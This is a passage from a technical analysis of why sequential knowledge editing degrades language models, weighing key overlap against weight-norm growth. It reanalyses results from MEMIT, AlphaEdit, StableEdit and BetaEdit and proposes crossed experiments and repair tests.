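Locality fell by 2.5 points, more than a fifth of its value at 1,000 edits. The paper doesn't give a score for the unedited Qwen3-8B, so the total loss is unknown. Low scores are normal on this test, which counts only the model's top choice. On Llama 3, GRACE and SERAC, two editors that don't change the model's weights, both scored 21.6, which is probably close to the unedited score. After 10,000 edits, the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8.

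Extending the Qwen3 curve back to zero edits gives a rough estimate of the unedited score. A square-root curve through the first and last points gives 12.5 and a straight line gives 11.6, so the total loss would be about a quarter of the original score or slightly more. The square-root curve fits the points in between a little better. At 5,000 edits, it predicts the observed 9.9, while the straight line predicts 10.2. This is only weak evidence for overlap in random directions, because the differences are tiny and the share of correct answers doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the shift in outputs.

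Some of the decline in a long run may have nothing to do with either cause. The paper computed the batch-equivalent update in three ways that are mathematically identical but round numbers differently. Recomputing the weights from the original ones each time matched batch editing. The version that updated both the weights and a stored inverse matrix step by step fell behind:

| Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | Efficacy, 2,000 edits | Efficacy, 10,000 edits | Locality, 10,000 edits |
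|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed from the original weights | 97.6 | 91.3 | 8.8 |
| Weights updated step by step | 96.9 | 88.2 | 8.1 |
| Weights and inverse updated step by step | 95.3 | 81.2 | 7.2 |

By the end, rounding error alone had lowered efficacy by ten points. Ordinary sequential editors also add each update to the previous matrix, so they may lose some accuracy in the same way.

### Specificity when the norm stays bounded

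Liu and colleagues' runs with rescaled values show how damage grows without runaway norms. They tested AlphaEdit with rescaling after 10,000 CounterFact edits and after the full stream of 20,877. For the shorter run, they also tried 500 edits per update:

| Specificity | Unedited | 10,000 edits, 500 per update | 10,000 edits, one per update | 20,877 edits, one per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 89.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
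| Qwen2.5 | 86.2 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-J | 83.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

The number of edits grew by a factor of 2.09 between the two single-edit runs. The loss of specificity grew by a factor of 1.37 on GPT-J, 1.33 on Qwen2.5, 1.17 on Llama 3 and 1.13 on GPT-2 XL. It would have grown by 2.09 if damage were proportional to the number of edits, and by 1.44 if damage were proportional to the square root of that number. Llama 3 and GPT-2 XL had already lost most of their margin over chance, so their scores may have been leveling off. These results are consistent with key overlap where the residuals point in mostly random directions, although the longer run probably also tested a different mix of facts.

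Changing the number of edits per update made little difference. One run edited 10,000 facts in 10,000 updates and the other edited the same facts in 20, but specificity differed by less than two points on every model. An ordinary editor can inherit inflated values at each update, so damage from feedback should depend heavily on the number of updates, while damage from overlap should depend mainly on the number of edits. With rescaling in place, the number of edits seems to matter more than the number of updates.

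Repeating the comparison without rescaling would be a useful test of feedback. Collapse points from different papers are also hard to compare when their batch sizes differ, since 10,000 edits in batches of 100 create only 100 opportunities for feedback.

### When early edits help later ones

*More Edits, More Stable* found that with a group of editors that includes UltraEdit and RLEdit, editing gets easier as edits accumulate. Neither cause, as described so far, predicts this. In one experiment on Llama 3, the second half of a long run of edits worked better when made after the first half than when made alone on the unedited model.

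These editors rely on the value gradient, which describes how the error on a new fact changes with the matrix's output. Lifelong normalization subtracts the average gradient over all edits so far and divides the result by the standard deviation:

$$\tilde v_t=\frac{v_t-m_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The editor then computes an update that moves the outputs against the normalized gradient, with a penalty on its size. Each new batch improves the estimates of $m_t$ and $\sigma_t$, and according to the paper, this is how early edits help.

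In the interference sum, the average gradient is the part that edits share. Subtracting it should remove the aligned part of what they write, so that the remaining directions mostly cancel. In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.02, removing all alignment would reduce the shift after 10,000 edits from 1,000 to 10. A poor estimate of the average leaves some alignment behind, so early edits can help by improving the estimate even though they also add interference. This interpretation fits the overlap account, but the study did not measure overlaps with unedited facts.

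The norm account explains less of the improvement. StableEdit, the paper's own editor, makes bounded, nearly orthogonal updates that should prevent runaway norm growth, but this explains only why later edits don't get worse.

A test with an unrelated set of facts supports the statistical explanation. StableEdit normally makes 2,000 warm-up edits from the same dataset as the main run. On Mistral, switching the warm-up to medical facts changed efficacy on ZsRE only from 87.4 to 87.6 and specificity from 50.3 to 51.3, so the knowledge in the early edits apparently mattered little. Removing the warm-up entirely also had a modest effect, lowering efficacy on 20,000 WikiBigEdit edits from 78.9 to 77.0.

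Without the normalization, the editor wrote almost nothing, and efficacy was 39.13, compared with 39.14 for the unedited model.

The theory assumes that the distribution of gradients changes less and less as editing continues. As evidence, the researchers show that their running estimates settle. But each new batch has less influence on a running average than the one before, so the average can settle even if the gradients keep fluctuating.

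The curves also reflect learning as well as damage. On Mistral, StableEdit's specificity on WikiBigEdit rose from 47.4 after about 17,000 edits to 56.5 after 500,000, compared with 41.6 for the unedited model, while efficacy fell from 78.9 to 74.5. As with UltraEdit's high specificity on ZsRE, editing seems to have taught the model something useful for the test questions, and that gain could hide a loss from key overlap.

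### Reading a knee in the curve

Scores often stay high over many edits and then drop suddenly. Exponential norm growth would produce this pattern, but gradual overlap damage can too, because shifts in the outputs don't affect the score until they change an answer.

Suppose outputs shift by $0.1\sqrt n$ after $n$ edits, and each neighboring answer changes once the shift reaches some value between 4 and 5. No answer changes during the first 1,600 edits, but all of them are wrong by 2,500. If these thresholds were instead spread evenly between 0 and 10, the same shift would lower the score gradually over 10,000 edits.

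It is better to plot the shift in outputs or the norm of the total update against the number of edits. On log-log axes, square-root growth gives a line with a slope of one half, and linear growth a slope of one. Exponential growth gives a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

Halving the residuals would be a stronger test, provided the edits still work. If the model collapses once its outputs have shifted by a fixed amount, halving the residuals should quadruple the number of edits before collapse when the directions are random and double it when they are aligned. Under feedback alone, with growth of 0.1% per edit, halving the starting size would delay collapse by about 693 edits, however long the run.

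Scores at widely spaced checkpoints give only a range for when the model failed. Liu and colleagues define the collapse point as the first checkpoint at which the combined score is 60 or lower, so the score fell to that level between the previous checkpoint and this one. For MEMIT on GPT-J, rescaling moved the collapse point from 1,600 to 3,200 edits. If the checkpoints were 400 edits apart, for example, rescaling could have delayed collapse by a factor of 1.75 to 2.7.

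Wide spacing between measurements can also make an uneven process look smooth. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, the weight norm fluctuated between edits, especially in GPT-J, so the main plots show only every 400th edit. This makes the trend easier to see, but a jump caused by one bad edit would look like steady growth between two points. Recording the norm after every edit takes little computation and would reveal such jumps.

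A run can also end before damage rises sharply. On Qwen2.5, UltraEdit's scores dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, while StableEdit's held up much better. A comparison that stopped at 400,000 would not have shown the drop.

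## Varying overlap and norm together

An edit moves another fact's output at the edited matrix by the key overlap times the length of the residual. Because the factors multiply, changing only one of them can't show how much of the damage each one causes. Suppose an unedited fact has an overlap of 0.04 with an edit, and earlier edits have stretched the residual from 5 to 50. The fact's output moves by 2. Returning the residual to 5 would cut that movement by 90%, to 0.2, and so would reducing the overlap to 0.004. Norm growth and overlap therefore each seem to account for 90% of the damage, which adds up to 180%.

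A better experiment tests all four combinations of the two factors. If their effects multiply, reducing both leaves a shift of 0.02. Any other result is an interaction, meaning that the level of one factor changes the effect of the other.

### Four collapse points on Llama 3

The closest published experiment is by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, an earlier title of their paper on norm anchors. They applied CounterFact edits one at a time with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, using either ordinary values or anchored ones, which they rescaled to a fixed length. These are the collapse points, at the usual threshold of 60:

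| Llama 3 | Ordinary values | Anchored values |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | None in 20,877 edits |

The paper gives the last figure as more than 21,000, but the stream has only 20,877 edits.

Anchoring multiplied MEMIT's collapse point by 3.75, and switching to AlphaEdit multiplied it by 10. If the two remedies worked independently, the collapse point with both would be 400 × 3.75 × 10 = 15,000 edits. The actual run was 39% longer than that, and the model still had a combined score of about 77 at the end.

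The figure of 15,000 is also what a simple product of overlap and residual predicts. If the shift after $n$ edits is $p\|r\|n^a$, and the model collapses when the shift reaches $D$, the collapse point is

$$n^*=\left(\frac{D}{p\,\|r\|}\right)^{1/a}$$

Halving the overlap multiplies this number by the same factor for any residual. With norm feedback, the benefit of lower overlap depends on whether the values are anchored. In the earlier example with growth of 0.1% per edit, halving the shift delays collapse by only about 693 edits. Once anchoring stops the feedback, halving the shift at least doubles the number of edits before collapse. If there is norm feedback, the last collapse point should therefore be above 15,000, unless lower overlap already slows the feedback considerably.

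The observed excess is in that direction, but it isn't firm evidence because the checkpoints give only a range for when each method collapsed. Scores from the paper's experiment on edit order narrow these ranges, if its default order used the same settings. Plain MEMIT still scored 85.9 after 300 edits, anchored MEMIT 80.3 after 1,000, and plain AlphaEdit 81.8 after 1,500. The prediction assuming independence could then be anywhere from 3,750 to 20,000 edits.

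Even the top of this range is below 20,877, so coarse checkpoints alone don't explain the excess. But the margin is only 4%, and collapse points vary much more than that with the order of the edits. With the largest writes first, plain MEMIT scored just 51.5 after 300 edits. The last run also ended before the model collapsed, so the size of any interaction is unknown.

The GPT-J results don't settle the question. Anchoring doubled MEMIT's collapse point and moved AlphaEdit's from 17,000 edits to beyond the end of the stream. If anchoring and AlphaEdit acted independently, anchoring would double AlphaEdit's collapse point too, to 34,000 edits, but testing that would take a stream 63% longer.

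Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that anchoring suppressed the explosive growth of the weight norm in every editor they tested, but they don't give the norm at the point where anchored MEMIT collapsed. If it was still close to its original value, collapse doesn't require runaway growth. The limit from their proof doesn't settle this, because it could be well above the original norm. Anchored MEMIT probably collapsed without explosive growth, and overlap between edits is an obvious candidate for the cause, since plain MEMIT doesn't protect the keys of earlier edits.

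### What else AlphaEdit changes

AlphaEdit reduces overlap, but it also slowed norm growth considerably in the runs by Gupta and colleagues, so the table may not vary overlap and norm independently.

AlphaEdit may not even reduce the disturbance of ordinary keys. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured what they call knowledge leakage, the norm of the combined change in output for a sample of existing keys:

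$$\|(W_n-W_0)K_0\|$$

Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, leakage kept growing with AlphaEdit and was often greater than with MEMIT. This makes "low overlap" a doubtful label for the AlphaEdit row, though it doesn't show that AlphaEdit's overlaps were larger, because leakage depends on the residuals as well as the overlaps.

Much of AlphaEdit's advantage may instead come from protecting the keys of earlier edits. Liu, Liu and Li prove that this protection makes the total weight change smaller, provided that no two updates have a negative inner product. Their experiment is consistent with this. As a control, they protected the same number of random subjects' keys instead, which slowed the growth of the total update somewhat but lowered edit success. Doubling MEMIT's protection of ordinary keys also lowered edit success, so it evidently matters which keys the editor protects.

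### Other crossed experiments

Liu, Liu and Li also crossed key overlap with the protection of earlier edits. BetaEdit, their editor, normally uses the key at the last token of the subject. For comparison, they used the last token of the whole prompt, which is often a common word such as "is" and therefore gives many edits similar keys. These are the results after 300 edits, including scores on the MMLU exam:

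| Key position | Earlier edits protected | Llama 3 efficacy | Llama 3 MMLU | Qwen3 efficacy | Qwen3 MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | No | 26.3 | 46.7 | 22.4 | 47.3 |
| End of prompt | Yes | 54.7 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| Subject | No | 79.7 | 57.0 | 82.4 | 60.2 |
| Subject | Yes | 96.8 | 60.1 | 98.0 | 62.9 |

On Llama 3, using the subject's key raised the MMLU score by 10 to 11 points with or without protection, and protection added about 3 points at either position, so the two effects were additive. By 2,000 edits, they were no longer additive. With both remedies, Llama 3 still had an efficacy of 95.6 and an MMLU score of 59.8. With only one or neither, efficacy was zero and MMLU was 10.0, about what a model scores on this measure if it always chooses the same letter.

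This is good evidence that high overlap between edits speeds up general collapse. It doesn't show whether the damage came through norm growth, because the norm wasn't held fixed for either factor. Editing at the end of the prompt may also work less well for reasons unrelated to overlap.

A different pair of remedies seems to remove some of the same damage. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* tested MEMIT and AlphaEdit with and without REVIVE, the filter that keeps updates away from the matrix's strongest directions. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the losses of specificity from the unedited score of 83.5 were:

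| Specificity lost, GPT-J | Without REVIVE | With REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 29.9 | 17.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 22.7 | 16.2 |

If the two remedies reduced the loss independently, the last figure would be 12.9. Both remedies limit overlap as well as norm growth, so we would expect some redundancy. The norm penalty's smaller benefit for AlphaEdit is consistent with this.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal. It uses one editor throughout and changes one layer, so that edits don't shift the keys.

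1. Choose a fixed set of probe facts, plus general tasks such as exam questions, and record their keys in the unedited model.
2. Assemble two streams of, say, 3,000 edits each from a large pool. One has high overlap with the probe and task keys, the other has low overlap.
3. Match the streams on relations, new answers and the overlap between edits, which affects forgetting and norm feedback.
4. Run each stream with free and with anchored values. Record the weight norm and every residual, because anchoring fixes the length of the value and not that of the residual.
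5. Stop each value search when the new answer reaches the same probability. In the anchored runs, the search should change only the value's direction. Compare the runs only while their success on direct and rephrased prompts is about equal.
6. Group the probes by overlap, and test general tasks and fluency separately.

The edited keys should also have similar lengths after whitening. For a single ROME edit, the norm of the update in whitened coordinates is $\|r\|/\|z_e\|$, and the typical overlap with ordinary keys is $1/\|z_e\|$. A stream with shorter whitened keys therefore overlaps more with ordinary text and also adds more to the weights. Matching the lengths keeps both effects equal across streams, while overlap with the chosen probes and tasks can still differ.

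MOSE, the editor from Xu and colleagues, would keep the norm exactly constant. But its spillover depends on similarity between outputs rather than keys, so choosing low-overlap keys wouldn't mean the same thing.

Suppose that the high-overlap stream has five times the overlap of the other and that free values lead to residuals four times as long. The relative damage under each explanation would be:

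| Edit stream and values | Only overlap matters | Only norm matters | Their product matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low overlap, anchored | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low overlap, free | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| High overlap, anchored | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| High overlap, free | 5 | 4 | 20 |

At the edited matrix, the algebra already guarantees the product. What the experiment would test is whether wrong answers and lost abilities follow the same pattern, and the two kinds of damage may differ:

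| | Local spillover | General collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Only overlap matters | Mostly on high-overlap probes, and no worse with free values | Earlier in the high-overlap stream, even with anchored values |
| Only norm matters | Similar for all probes, and only with free values | With free values, after about the same number of edits in both streams |
| Their product matters | Worst on high-overlap probes with free values, and reduced by anchoring | First with high overlap and free values, last with low overlap and anchored values |

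The result could be mixed, for example with local spillover following the product and general collapse following only the norm. Liu, Liu and Li's results show that one kind of damage can be much worse than the other. After 10,000 BetaEdit edits to Llama 3, specificity had fallen from 21.8 to 10.2 on a test that counts only the model's top choice, but the MMLU score was still 57.4.

A model's general ability can also collapse while its editing scores look normal. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen2.5. The model's MMLU accuracy fell from 62.8% to 27.5%, close to chance, while edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal. Anyone using editing scores to locate the collapse point would have missed this drop.

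Each run should continue until the model collapses, with frequent checkpoints, and each condition should be repeated with several random orders of the edits. In one of Anand's tests, which used ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of weights added to Mistral, the measured harm varied more than threefold between three orders of the same 1,000 edits. With only one run per condition, a researcher could easily mistake such variation for an interaction between overlap and norm.

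### Two proposed repair tests

Repairing a collapsed model in two different ways could show which kind of damage caused the collapse. These tests are also proposals.

One test shrinks the edited matrix to its original norm by multiplying it by $\|W_0\|/\|W_n\|$. This reduces the layer's contribution to the residual stream without changing the direction of any output. If fluency and general abilities return but neighboring facts stay wrong, the excess norm probably caused the general collapse, and spillover through overlapping keys is a good explanation for the remaining errors.

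The other test removes the update's effect on chosen probe keys. If these keys are the columns of $K_p$, and are linearly independent, the repaired matrix is

$$\hat W=W_n-(W_n-W_0)K_p\left(K_p^\top C^{-1}K_p\right)^{-1}K_p^\top C^{-1}$$

This matrix restores the original outputs for the probe keys and changes the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible on average. It is in effect a ROME-style edit that writes the old values back. If the model then recalls the repaired facts correctly but still gets similar unrepaired facts wrong, the shift at the repaired keys caused the errors. If it still gets the repaired facts wrong too, the errors come from somewhere else, perhaps from other words in the prompt or from the large outputs that the layer still produces for those words.

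The earlier two-by-two example shows the difference. An edit changed the identity matrix into

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and moved the output for the probe (0.6, 0.8) from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 3.8). Shrinking $W_1$ to its original norm gives (0.16, 1.03), which is about the right length but points in the wrong direction. Removing the effect at the probe key, without whitening, gives

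$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3.2&-1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

and the probe returns exactly (0.6, 0.8) again. But the edited key now returns (1, 3.2) instead of (1, 5), so the repair has undone 36% of the edit. It has also damaged the key (0, 1), which the edit had left alone and which now returns (0, −1.4). In thousands of dimensions, most keys overlap much less with a probe, so the side effects should be smaller. Facts with nearly identical keys would still be a problem, because repairing one would undo an edit to the other.

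Shrinking the matrix also weakens its original contents along with the edits. In the GPT-J run where MEMIT raised the norm almost 200-fold, shrinking would leave the original weights at only 0.5% of their strength. The model might then recover only because the layer now has little effect on the output. Setting the same matrix to zero in another copy of the model would show how well the model works without it.

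Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that the residual stream can get shorter even as the edited matrix grows, so matching the weight norm may also not restore a layer's normal share of the stream. A second version of the test should therefore match the length of the layer's output on ordinary text.

An experimenter can also test the two repairs separately and together by comparing the collapsed model with a shrunk copy, a copy with repaired probe keys, and a copy that was shrunk and then repaired. If only the last copy recalls a fact correctly, both kinds of damage were causing the error.

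### Published repairs

Anand comes closest to these tests. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5, he saved the weight changes for all five edited layers and applied different subsets of them to the original model. He measured how strongly the model preferred a retrieved passage's answer to its own on unedited facts. In an unedited model, this preference varies widely between facts, and editing reduced its spread to 62% of the original.

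Applying any one layer's changes had almost no effect, leaving the spread at 97% to 103%. Removing any one layer's changes from the full update brought it back to 79% to 85%, about halfway. Together, the five layers therefore seem to explain almost nothing when added one at a time, but more than twice the total effect when removed one at a time. The same problem arises with overlap and norm, and repairing a single layer could be just as misleading.

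Anand also compared the edits with random noise of the same norm in each layer. MMLU accuracy was 62.8% before the edits, 62.5% with the noise and 60.5% after the MEMIT edits. The noise also had almost no effect on the spread, so the size of the update alone doesn't explain the damage. Much stronger noise reduced MMLU accuracy to 37.3%, which shows that a large enough change can cause general damage without writing any facts. But the MEMIT model hadn't collapsed, so the experiment doesn't show which repair would restore a collapsed model.

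*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) reports a test similar to the shrink test. As the researchers set more of the update's columns to zero, the model's internal representations of recalled facts moved back toward those of the original model. They attribute this to the smaller update norm. However, in the notation used here, each column of an update acts on one entry of the key, so zeroing columns also changes the overlaps.

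The method most similar to the probe-key repair comes from *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026). It reverses chosen edits by shrinking singular components of the edited matrix, while largely preserving the other edits. On Llama 3 edited with MEMIT, general abilities stayed close to those of the edited model. But the method targets edited facts, and a test of spillover would have to recover facts that nobody meant to change.

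The weight mask in *One Mask to Rule Them All* also recovers original answers, which suggests that an edit can hide a fact without erasing it. In training, the researchers applied the same mask to a separate edited matrix for each fact, so the mask learned to reverse individual edits. This doesn't show whether it could recover any original answers after thousands of edits to the same matrix.
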